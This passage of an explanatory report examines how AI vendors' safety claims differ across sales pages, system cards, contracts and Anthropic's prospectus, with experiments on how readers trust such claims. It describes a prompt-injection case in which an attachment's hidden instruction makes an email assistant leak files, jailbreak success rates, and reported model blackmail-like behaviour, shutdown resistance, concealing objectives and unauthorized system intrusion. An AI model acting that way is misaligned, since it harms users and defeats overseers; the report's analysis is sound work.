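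A critic of Anthropic could also pick a convenient unit. In the Shade test, the extra safeguards lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of scenarios with a success from 8 to 11. A salesperson could cite the lower rate and a critic the higher count, but neither would have good evidence that the safeguards had helped or hurt. Anthropic explains that the additional scenarios went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and that the difference could easily be chance. The comparison with Mythos Preview is more informative, because Shade failed in all 8,000 attempts against it.

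A real "over 99%" claim appeared in July, after the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's models because of a jailbreak technique. Before the models returned, Anthropic added a classifier, a program that screens requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers one known technique. If a reseller shortened it to "blocks over 99% of jailbreaks", the claim would be much broader and have no evidence behind it.

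Any sales page has room for an honest summary of the Shade result, which is only one clause longer than the flattering version: "In a test on coding tasks, 0.41% of attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 200 attempts got into 11 of 40 systems."

### The same model in an app and through an API

Some limits depend on how a customer buys the model. People can use Claude or ChatGPT in the developer's own app, while companies like the broker's vendor connect their software to the model through an API, an interface for sending it requests. The same safeguards can work quite differently there:

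| Situation | In the developer's own app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's safeguards flag a request | The app switches to an Opus model and tells the user | The request fails, unless the vendor has set up a fallback |
| Astra's monitor pauses a task | ChatGPT or Codex may ask the user to review the action | The task stops |
| Fable 5 responds appropriately in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm | 96% (± 6) | 58% (± 14) |

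The 58% is for the model without a system prompt, so a vendor that writes a good one should do better. In the card, Anthropic recommends that vendors add comparable safeguards when users may be in distress. But a vendor that quoted the 96% to its customers would be describing Anthropic's app instead of its own product. Nothing Anthropic wrote would be false, and the card lists both numbers in the same table.

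The sales page for Fable 5.2 handles the first difference well by stating that API customers must configure the fallback themselves. But the broker buys from the vendor, so it may not see that page. If the vendor missed the instruction, the broker would find only that some emails never got a reply.

### A restriction that users couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it restricted the model's help with building competing frontier language models, including work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a large model across many machines. Anthropic told users when its other new safeguards triggered, but for this restriction it wrote in the system card that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Researchers who triggered it would not know they were getting deliberately weaker help.

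The reported trigger rates were 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organizations. These averages understate how much the restriction could affect the few people it was aimed at. If every organization sent the same number of queries, 30% of the queries from affected organizations would have been weakened. AI developers probably send far more queries than average, so the true share was likely much lower, though still well above 0.03%.

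Anthropic gave safety as its main reason. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic intended the safeguard to stop the developers most willing to ignore that ban. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in not helping competitors, and the two motives are hard to separate because both would justify the same restriction.

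There is a reasonable argument for hiding a safeguard of this kind. People can see exactly which requests trigger a visible block, so they can keep rewording a request until it gets through. To compensate, the company has to block more broadly and interrupt more innocent users, whereas a hidden safeguard can be narrower.

The main objection to hidden safeguards is that they make every user doubt the product. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training a model can't tell whether the question was too hard, the model made a mistake or the company weakened the answer on purpose. The researcher might even publish the result as evidence of what the model can do. Far more people would worry about this than would trigger the restriction. On Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's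 position. He called the hidden restriction "the damaging part" and complained that it was "under the fold" in the system card.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Since June 11, the restriction has worked like the other new safeguards. The app visibly switches to an Opus model, and API customers get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic rewrote the section of the card to match.

The case is unusual because Anthropic hid the limit in the product but disclosed it in the document for engineers. Lambert has a point that most customers would never have found it in such a long card. But enough people read the card to force a change in 48 hours, which could hardly have happened if the paragraph had been in a confidential questionnaire answer. Public technical documents can help executives who never open them, as long as other people read them and complain.

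The sales page for Fable 5.2 lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as the areas where safeguards limit the model. It doesn't mention AI development, so a company that builds training systems can't tell from the page whether the restriction on that work still applies.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic described interruptions in September

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave customers very different messages about how often safeguards would interrupt their work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including long-running agent tasks and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and promised 85% fewer interruptions for medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according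 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

Axios describes Anthropic's tone as commercially friendly and OpenAI's as more sober. It links the contrast to the companies' plans to sell shares, since both had to convince investors that they were growing and governments that they were safe. The share sales may partly explain the contrast, but the companies also had different news to report. OpenAI had more interruptions to announce because it was adding monitors to the first model that it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Anthropic was loosening safeguards that customers had complained about for three months.

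OpenAI told API customers that a flagged task would stop, but said only that this would happen "sometimes" or "occasionally." Those words could mean one task in 20 or one in 20,000, so a company can't estimate how many jobs will stop overnight.

Anthropic's percentages are relative reductions, so they are hard to use without a starting number, even though they look more precise. A company that had 100 biology interruptions a month could expect about 15 after an 85% cut, but a company that had only two would barely notice the change.

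The starting date is also unclear. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had already cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in early August. If September's 85% came on top of that, the company with 100 interruptions in June would have been down to about two. If Anthropic was counting the same cut again, the company would still have had 15. The second reading is more likely because Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 uses Fable 5 at launch as the baseline. In that case, a customer who had already benefited from the August change might have noticed no difference in September.

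The percentage alone also doesn't show whether the safeguards make fewer mistakes, because some of the blocked requests were presumably dangerous and more of those may now get through. In August, Anthropic still barred work that could serve both medicine and weapons, including virology and toxicology, so a virologist would have seen blocks fall by much less than 85%.

In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, but adds that the safeguards still block some harmless uses and trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, another of its models. The percentages lack this qualification, which an executive choosing between the two models would find more helpful than either figure.

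The same summary shows why documents need to match over time. It gives the new rating of misalignment risk, which had risen from "very low" to "low". But the summary of the June card had already given the risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic later corrected the June summary to "very low". The error overstated the risk Anthropic saw in the June model, so it can't have been meant to reassure anyone. But a reader who had seen only the original June summary would have found "low" in both documents and concluded that nothing had changed.

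## What vendors say in contracts and prospectuses

If a salesperson calls a safeguard strong and it later fails, the customer often has no grounds to sue. But customers can sue over a broken contract, and shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, the document a company files when it sells shares. Lawyers therefore check the wording of both, which makes these documents useful for judging sales claims, though lawyers have as much incentive to emphasize risks as salespeople do to play them down.

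### Terms for consumers

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that EU consumers had to accept in November 2025 to use six AI services: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two annotators per service answered 59 questions, using 21 documents in all. All six companies disclaimed warranties, gave no assurance about accuracy, performance or stability, and kept the right to change the service without notice. Paying customers got no better terms than those with free accounts.

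A vendor with an excellent filter and a vendor with a poor one would both disclaim accuracy, probably in similar words, so a consumer can't use the terms to tell a good safeguard from a bad one. Makers of ordinary software also write confident sales pages and cautious disclaimers, so a contrast between the two is by itself weak evidence that an AI company is hiding something.

The terms also make users solely responsible for keeping the model's output within the provider's rules, although the provider gives them no information about how the model works and no control over it. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. But a clause that a court would strike out can still discourage a customer from complaining.

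The annotators found the terms hard to read. In 86 cases, nearly a quarter of the total, the two annotators reading the same terms gave different answers or only one found an answer. A team member with experience of legal terms then settled the differences, but an ordinary customer has no such help when accepting the terms.

### Terms for coding agents

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 documents, as they stood in February 2026, covering nine agents that write software. The vendors typically let customers own the code and make them responsible for whether it works and is legal. OpenAI requires users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Anthropic's consumer terms put use of the service "solely at your own risk" and limit what the company owes a customer to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

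The vendors differ more on who pays when an outsider sues. The vendors of two coding tools, Replit and Cursor, require customers to cover certain losses that those customers cause them. OpenAI instead covers some enterprise customers against certain claims about the model's output, but it excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features".

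Treude worries most that these terms treat an agent's actions as its user's own. That made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected one suggestion at a time. An agent may now change 40 files overnight, and its user is responsible for all 40 before seeing any of them. If a sales page promises work without supervision while the terms require the customer to review the output, an executive who reads the page and a lawyer who reads the terms will have quite different ideas of what their company is buying.

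Most of this evidence is about consumers and individual programmers. Pandit and colleagues left out enterprise accounts, and the $100 limit Treude cites comes from Anthropic's consumer terms. The insurance broker would sign a business contract, which can have more generous terms, especially if the customer is large enough to negotiate.

### Who pays when the broker's filter fails

Business contracts vary, so the one below is invented, like its figures. The broker pays its vendor $60,000 a year. A stranger hides an instruction in an attachment, and the assistant obeys it by emailing 3,000 customers' files to the stranger. Informing the customers, hiring lawyers and settling claims costs the broker $400,000. Three clauses determine how much of this the vendor pays:

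- A warranty is a promise about the product. The vendor has promised that the assistant will work much as its documentation describes, so the broker has a claim only if the documentation made the filter sound better than it was.
- A liability cap is the most that the vendor has to pay. Here it is one year's fees, so even a broker with a perfect claim gets $60,000 and bears the other $340,000.
- An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the customer. The vendor covers claims that the assistant's replies infringe someone's copyright. The broker's customers are suing over leaked files, so this indemnity is no help.

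The broker could have asked for a higher cap on the vendor's liability for leaks, say three years' fees. If the vendor expects a leak of this size at one customer in 100 each year, the extra $120,000 of cover would cost it about $1,200 a year on average. At one customer in ten, it would cost $12,000. The broker could judge confidence in the filter better from the price the vendor quotes for the higher cap than from the word "strong". Grossman made the same argument about warranties from sellers who can't prove quality directly.

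A vendor's refusal to raise the cap is harder to interpret. The vendor may distrust its filter, or it may trust the filter but fear that one new attack could work against every customer in the same week. With 200 customers, the higher cap would then expose it to $36 million in claims, which could bankrupt a small company.

A condition like OpenAI's, which ties the indemnity to the use of safety features, creates another risk for the buyer. Suppose an engineer at the broker switches off a filter because it keeps interrupting harmless emails. The firm may have lost its cover, even though the vendor told everyone the truth. The engineer didn't know the indemnity depended on the filter, and the compliance officer relying on the indemnity had no reason to know the filter was off.

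### Attaching a model card to the contract

A vendor and a customer can make a model card binding by attaching it to their contract. Otherwise, the card may have no contractual force. Even a page linked from the terms is not always part of them. Pandit and colleagues had to check this when choosing which documents to study, and OpenAI's consumer terms expressly exclude the company's privacy policy. Business contracts often contain an entire-agreement clause, under which nothing outside the contract counts as a promise. This can exclude the sales pitch and questionnaire answers as well as the card.

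Suppose the broker attaches a card to the contract reporting that test attacks succeeded 2% of the time when placed in the text of an email and 20% of the time when placed in an attachment. If the filter lets through half of the same attacks, the broker can argue that the product is worse than the vendor described. But if the filter performs as stated and one malicious attachment gets through, the vendor can point out that the contract the broker signed included the 20% figure. An accurate card therefore protects both sides, and the broker gains less from attaching it than it might expect.

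A test result describes the past, so a statement like "In September, 20% of attacks succeeded" doesn't commit the vendor to anything in March. A usable promise would name the test, the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks, how often the vendor will repeat the test, and what the customer gets if the vendor misses the target.

The contract also has to specify which version of the card it means. Anthropic corrected its June card two days after publishing it, so a contract that referred to "the current card" would have changed without either party signing anything. A vendor that rents its model from another company has a further reason to resist such a term, since it would be promising results that the other company measured and can alter.

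Making the cards contractually binding could also make them worse. The engineers who write them now have some freedom to admit faults, partly because few customers can sue over the contents. If every figure became a promise, lawyers would want to approve it, and "20% in attachments" might become "effectiveness may vary". A short contract annex promising three or four test results would give the buyer most of the benefit without making the full card binding.

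### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains the preliminary prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total.

Under US law, people who buy the shares can sue if the final filing contains an important false statement, or if it leaves out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A prospectus that says "The filter stops 98% of prompt injections in the text of an email" could therefore lead to a lawsuit even though the claim is true, if it omits the figure for attachments and that figure mattered to investors. The October version was still a draft, with a notice on its cover that the information "is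 not complete and may be changed".

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 69,800 words (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Much of it covers ordinary business problems, such as the company's commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. The safety passages mix events that could happen with events that already have. The table separates the two, drawing on Mills, Nolan (2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and ABC News (2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

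| Subject | What Anthropic warns could happen | What Anthropic reports has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | They may be outdated or fail to work as intended | People have circumvented them |
| Misaligned behavior | It could undermine safety research or take models outside Anthropic's control | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down |
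| Monitoring | Models could work too fast for human reviewers to follow | Models have become better at circumventing oversight |
| Tests of hacking ability | | Four models got into real outside systems without authorization |

Any AI developer could copy most of the middle column into its own filing, so readers learn little about Anthropic from it. The right-hand column is more informative. Mills describes one of the hacking incidents, in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

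The warning about misaligned behavior partly concerns Anthropic's own use of its models. They write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that misbehavior in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models. Customers who buy those later models would inherit the problem.

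Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". A reassuring alignment score in any other vendor document is weaker evidence if the model can hide what the test looks for. The 43% figure for evaluation awareness, which engineers got two weeks later in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, raises the same concern.

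Anthropic describes the safeguards as "robust" on the sales page for Claude Fable 5.2, but ABC News quotes its admission in the filing that they "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them. Both descriptions can be accurate, because robust safeguards can still be circumvented. An undated Anthropic information sheet for business customers cites research suggesting that Claude models are "more resistant to jailbreaks and more trustworthy" than other leading models. That claim only compares Claude with its competitors, so it could also be true of a model with many weaknesses. A buyer who read only the sales page would miss the admission that Anthropic made to investors.

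### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic also uses safety as a selling point in its prospectus. On the cover, it says its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the company presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI and courts business customers by emphasizing how seriously it takes safety.

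A company with this reputation may find it less embarrassing than others to publish alarming warnings. The State of AI, a website, argues that talking about existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity) used to have unusually little downside for Anthropic because it made the company stand out, and that the same words mean more in a prospectus, where the company is liable for them. Economists draw roughly the same distinction between cheap talk and claims that carry a penalty. However, companies are mostly held liable for warning too little. Overstating a danger may put off some investors, but it is much less likely to lose a lawsuit.

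Anthropic also admitted that its two aims can conflict. Its success depends largely on building the best models, but it warned that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A business customer attracted by Anthropic's reputation for caution would probably want to know this before signing a long contract.

### Boilerplate or understatement?

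Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that companies selling shares have to display the risks "very clearly". A lawyer who leaves out a risk that later materializes may have to explain the omission in court, while listing an extra risk has little downside. On this view, the prospectus differs from the sales page mostly because different people wrote them for different purposes, and a long list of risks doesn't mean the company thinks any of them is likely.

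The lengths of other companies' risk sections partly support this. In Mills's comparison, the risk section of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum had 50,400 words, against 15,600 for Meta, so a company that doesn't sell a chatbot can also have a long risk section. The closest comparison with another AI developer is SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), because SpaceX owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risks out of more than 250 for SpaceX (at most 15%) and 93 out of 335 for Anthropic (28%). SpaceX's 38 pages also cover rockets, so very little of that space may be about AI. The page counts don't show whether SpaceX faced fewer dangers or just described them more briefly.

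In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that such filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate, but thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical matter, and plays down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

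The sentence that ABC News quotes supports the point about grammar. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", so Anthropic attributes the worry to various people without committing itself to it. That wording is mild compared with the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who Nolan reports has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But Amodei's number is a personal guess, and a company would struggle to defend it in court as a measured risk. Anthropic was more direct elsewhere in the filing, where it warned in its own voice that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

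Mills, by contrast, calls the filing unusually candid. She compares it with what other companies tell investors, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere, so they disagree less than they seem to. A filing can be far more alarming than Meta's and still be milder than what the company's own chief executive says. If Mowshowitz is right about the willingness to make sacrifices, the filing is tailored for investors, who would worry about a company that might give up revenue for safety. But his evidence is his own close reading, and he takes the danger of extinction more seriously than most people who read prospectuses.

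The warnings are written for investors, not customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. For example, Anthropic describes misuse of its models as a threat to its business and reputation. Nolan reports a warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The broker's $340,000 loss would be a disaster for a firm with 400 employees, but it is far too small to interest the buyers of $93.5 billion in shares.

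## What readers take from safety claims: experiments and surveys

No published experiment seems to have randomly given executives, compliance staff and engineers different versions of a safety claim and then checked what they believed. Researchers would need to do this to find out whether vendors' documents mislead people. The closest experiment tested two documents on developers, compliance experts and the public, but it didn't include executives or involve a purchase. Other experiments cover parts of the question, mostly with members of the public.

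### Do readers distrust silence?

In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) found that many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a sender withheld information. The sender had information and the receiver had to act without it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. The experiment tested the unravelling argument, which holds that a seller gains nothing by hiding a bad result because buyers will assume the worst.

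An invented example shows how this mistake benefits senders. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can show it or keep quiet but can't lie. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 whenever they see nothing. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by keeping quiet. Their numbers average 1.5, so receivers overrate them by a full point on average. If receivers lowered their guess to 1.5, senders with a 2 would start showing it, and only senders with a 1 would keep quiet.

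In the experiment, the amount senders withheld closely followed how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were right on average.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust among receivers who didn't get repeated feedback, and buyers of AI products rarely get such feedback. The insurance broker may buy an assistant once every few years and never learn the figure the vendor left out, while the vendor pitches every week and soon learns which omissions customers don't question.

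Real buyers could be easier to mislead than the receivers in such a game, because those receivers know the sender has something to disclose. But buyers also have colleagues, more time, and more money at stake, so the laboratory result can't show how large the error is in an actual purchase.

### A short card against a long report

Specialists already recommend tailoring. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, for example, a 2025 paper on structured arguments that a system is safe, advises communicating differently with different audiences because senior officials may lack the expertise of technical reviewers. However, a simpler document may leave its readers worse informed.

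In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a short visual card about an AI system with a longer report covering the same subjects. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public through the research recruitment website Prolific. Each participant read about two systems, a supermarket checkout that recognizes faces and a camera that reads license plates, using the card for one and the report for the other. After each document, the professionals wrote an email advising an ethics committee for or against the system, while members of the public wrote to the company using it.

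Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the participant had read.

| Group | Email quality with the report | Email quality with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
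| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card did better than the report with all three groups, including the two that one would expect to want the detail. Developers and compliance experts preferred the card at the same rate and wrote about equally good emails with it. Developers gained more in arguments per email, going from 2.61 with the report to 3.53 with the card, while compliance experts went from 2.95 to only 3.26. Overall, Bogucka and colleagues found less of a difference between groups than *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) would suggest. Participants in that interview study about AI labels predicted that people would need different things depending on how much they knew about AI.

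The focus groups that shaped the card are weak evidence about what each profession wants. Only three of the 12 participants were compliance experts, and all three worked in academia. One of them asked for the system's risk level and an explanation of how the company had decided on it. One developer asked for the sources of the training data and the model's accuracy, but another wanted a star rating for safety.

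The scores also don't measure whether readers formed true beliefs. An email got a 5 if it was specific, made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations, so a reader who believed a false claim could still have scored a 5. The card may also have had an advantage, because its headings are similar to those topics.

The experiment supports the view that shortening a document needn't make its readers less able to argue about the risks. But the researchers wrote both versions, had nothing to sell, and kept the risks in the card, whereas a vendor's summary might leave them out. One developer suspected a gap, writing that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Buyers need that wariness, although in this case the card covered the same subjects as the report.

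### True details that mislead

Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and others in which people without technical training found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but the short card slightly lowered their trust in the AI. A longer document can therefore make a product look more trustworthy to people who don't follow the details.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested how people respond to a deliberately unfair model. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify, and that everyone else would pass. They randomly divided 83 people into three groups, who each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and where the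 model came from. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also reported more trust in it than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. The groups' ratings of the model's gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ reliably.

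One of the true details was the model's accuracy of 93.7%, which is lower than the 94.8% a model would have scored by passing every candidate. A vendor could make an email filter sound impressive in the same way. If 1% of incoming emails are malicious, a filter that does nothing classifies 99% of emails correctly.

This is the best experimental evidence that a selective account can mislead people without containing a false statement. But it comes from a small sample of people who weren't buying anything, and the researchers chose an extreme model. An engineer who knew to ask which inputs the model used could have found the problem.

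### Does it help to state the limit?

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK different introductions to an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for cancer. Some saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result. Everyone then judged the quality of 15 predictions and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

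Only the warning about altered photographs reliably affected how closely people's trust matched the system's performance, and only when they judged individual predictions. The predictions people happened to see mattered substantially more than the introduction they got. People didn't get steadily better at judging the system over the 15 cases, though they never learned which predictions were correct. The broker's staff also wouldn't get this feedback if the assistant followed a hidden instruction and nobody noticed.

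A general warning may change what people say about an AI system more than what they do with it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. They saw either no label or one of three increasingly serious warnings. The mildest, which said only that they were talking to an AI, made no detectable difference. The stronger two lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. A drop of 0.18 means that about 57% of the people who saw no label trusted the chatbot's morals more than the average person who saw the warning did. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and the drop in performance trust was below that threshold. The labels had little effect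 on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people.

These warnings are much vaguer than "one in five attacks in attachments gets through", which gives the broker a reason to switch attachments off. A specific warning that readers could act on might change behavior more, but neither experiment tested one.

### Labels and certificates

Experiments on labels have mostly found small or inconsistent effects. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word didn't significantly change how they judged three specific scenarios. But those who read "trustworthy" expected the technology to be easier to use and considered it more benevolent, a quality engineers can't test.

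Certificates have a mixed record too. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on programs that give investment advice, reviews a 2024 study that found no effect from AI certification labels and other research in which seals on shopping websites increased trust. It also describes a proposed "tipping point", a level of trust in the product above which a label adds nothing. If that is right, a certificate helps most when a product looks doubtful without one. In a survey covered by the same review, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors said professional designations or certificates were very important in choosing a financial adviser. People may value certificates in general but pay little attention to a particular one when they see it.

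*What's documented in AI?* (2024) came closest to measuring real choices, through a field experiment on Hugging Face. The experiment added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The models' average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while a comparison group showed no significant change.

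This doesn't conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding that safety keywords had almost no relationship with downloads. The new cards described the models in general, so users may have come for the instructions and ignored the safety information. Downloading is also free, and the user doesn't have to persuade a compliance officer.

### Surveys of executives and their staff

Companies that sell security products have published several surveys comparing executives with their staff. Heimdal, one such company, found in 2026 that 29% of US executives and vice presidents thought their organization had AI risk "under control", compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who handle that risk. The UK figures were 18% and 11%. The survey covered 1,000 IT professionals in the two countries, according to Compare the Cloud's *Executives Say AI Risk Is Under Control*.

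Heimdal benefits when companies believe they lack control over AI, which is a reason to distrust the low overall figures. It is less clearly a reason to distrust the difference between roles, though Heimdal could also use a story about complacent executives in its advertising. Most of the US executives weren't complacent, since 71% didn't say the risk was under control. The question was about the whole organization, including staff who paste customer data into chatbots, and an executive could answer it without having read anything from a vendor.

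Two other surveys suggest that executives may be more positive about AI whatever the question. Exabeam, another security company, commissioned a 2025 survey of 1,000 cybersecurity professionals, in which 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts reported productivity gains from AI (Digitalisation World, *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*). That gap is more than twice the US gap in Heimdal's survey, and the question was not about safeguards. Darktrace, which sells AI for security, asked how independently the AI in respondents' security operations could act. Slightly more executives (18%) than respondents overall (14%) answered "high".

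Differences like these can arise even if vendors' documents influence no one. Practitioners see more of what goes wrong, which may make them more worried. In Heimdal's survey, 56% of UK teams with full visibility into their organization's use of AI named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. But the worry could also have come first, since worried teams have more reason to install monitoring. Executives may also understand "under control" to mean that someone is responsible for the problem, while practitioners take it to mean that the controls work.

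The executives and practitioners surveyed may also work at different companies. Suppose 30% of people at well-run companies are confident, compared with 5% elsewhere, whatever their job. If nine in ten of the executives but only one in ten of the practitioners came from well-run companies, about 28% of executives and 8% of practitioners would be confident. Those figures nearly match Heimdal's US result, even though role has no effect in this example. Real samples are unlikely to be so lopsided, but a smaller imbalance could explain part of the gap.

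Interviews can't settle the matter either. Kuehnert and colleagues asked officials how useful they found the FactSheet, but an official who has believed a misleading answer can't report having been misled.

### An experiment that would separate readers from documents

An experiment could use the broker's email assistant, whose filter lets through 2% of attacks in the text of emails and 20% of those in attachments. The researchers would recruit 300 people from each of three jobs (executives, compliance staff and engineers) and give each person one of three documents at random:

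- a sales page that mentions only the 98% success rate on email text
- a sales page of the same length that adds the weakness on attachments
- an extract from the system card with both figures

Because the two sales pages are equally short, comparing them would show the effect of the omission. Every participant would then estimate how many of 100 malicious attachments get through (the correct answer is 20) and say whether they would buy the product and with what precautions. The estimate measures what participants believe, and the answer about buying measures whether that belief affects what they would do. Researchers could pay a bonus for accurate estimates, as Ventura and colleagues did. They could also hide the study's purpose until the end, as in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information whose participants thought it was a general study of attitudes.

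The results might look like this for two of the jobs and two of the documents. (The numbers are invented.)

| Average estimate of attacks getting through, out of 100 | One-sided sales page | System card extract |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 5 | 16 |
| Engineers | 12 | 19 |

Executives normally read the sales page and engineers read the card, so a survey would find estimates of 5 and 19 but couldn't explain the gap of 14. The experiment could, because giving executives the card raises their estimate by 11, which leaves 3 points due to differences between the two groups of readers. If executives guessed 5 whichever document they read, rewriting the sales page would be pointless.

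With 100 people for each combination of job and document, a study could detect a large difference in purchase rates but not a subtle one, because the margin of error on the difference would be up to about 14 percentage points. Specialists are harder to recruit than the public, but they can be assigned reading at random. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of several texts, such as a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or an ordinary news article, but none of the texts was a vendor's description of a product.

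*AI Leads Initial Vendor Discovery* (2026) reports that 72% of 335 business professionals surveyed by G2, a software review site, used AI to sort through vendors' material before deciding what to look at more closely. A fourth group in the experiment could therefore read an AI-written summary of the system card, which might omit the sentence about attachments even though nobody at the vendor chose to leave it out.

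Purchases also involve several people, so a second stage could team an executive, a compliance officer and an engineer, give each the document they would normally see, and let them exchange memos before deciding. Researchers could then count the engineers who mention attachments, the memos that keep the warning, and the executives who still guess 5.

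## Outside tests of claims made to particular professions

A product can fall short of a vendor's claim even when the buyer fully understands the claim. Outside researchers have tested claims about tools sold to law firms, universities and hospitals, and regulators have taken action over detectors and hospital software.

Suppose the insurance broker's vendor claims that its filter stops 98% of prompt injections, but an outside tester measures 85%. Such a gap has at least three possible explanations.

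- The claim may be false, because the filter never stopped 98% of any kind of attack.
- The claim may be true of a narrower test. Perhaps the vendor only tried attacks in the text of emails, and the tester added attachments.
- The product may have changed. Perhaps the vendor measured 98% in March and switched to a different model in June.

The tester's 85% fits all three, so someone also has to find out what the vendor tested and when.

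### Legal research tools sold to law firms

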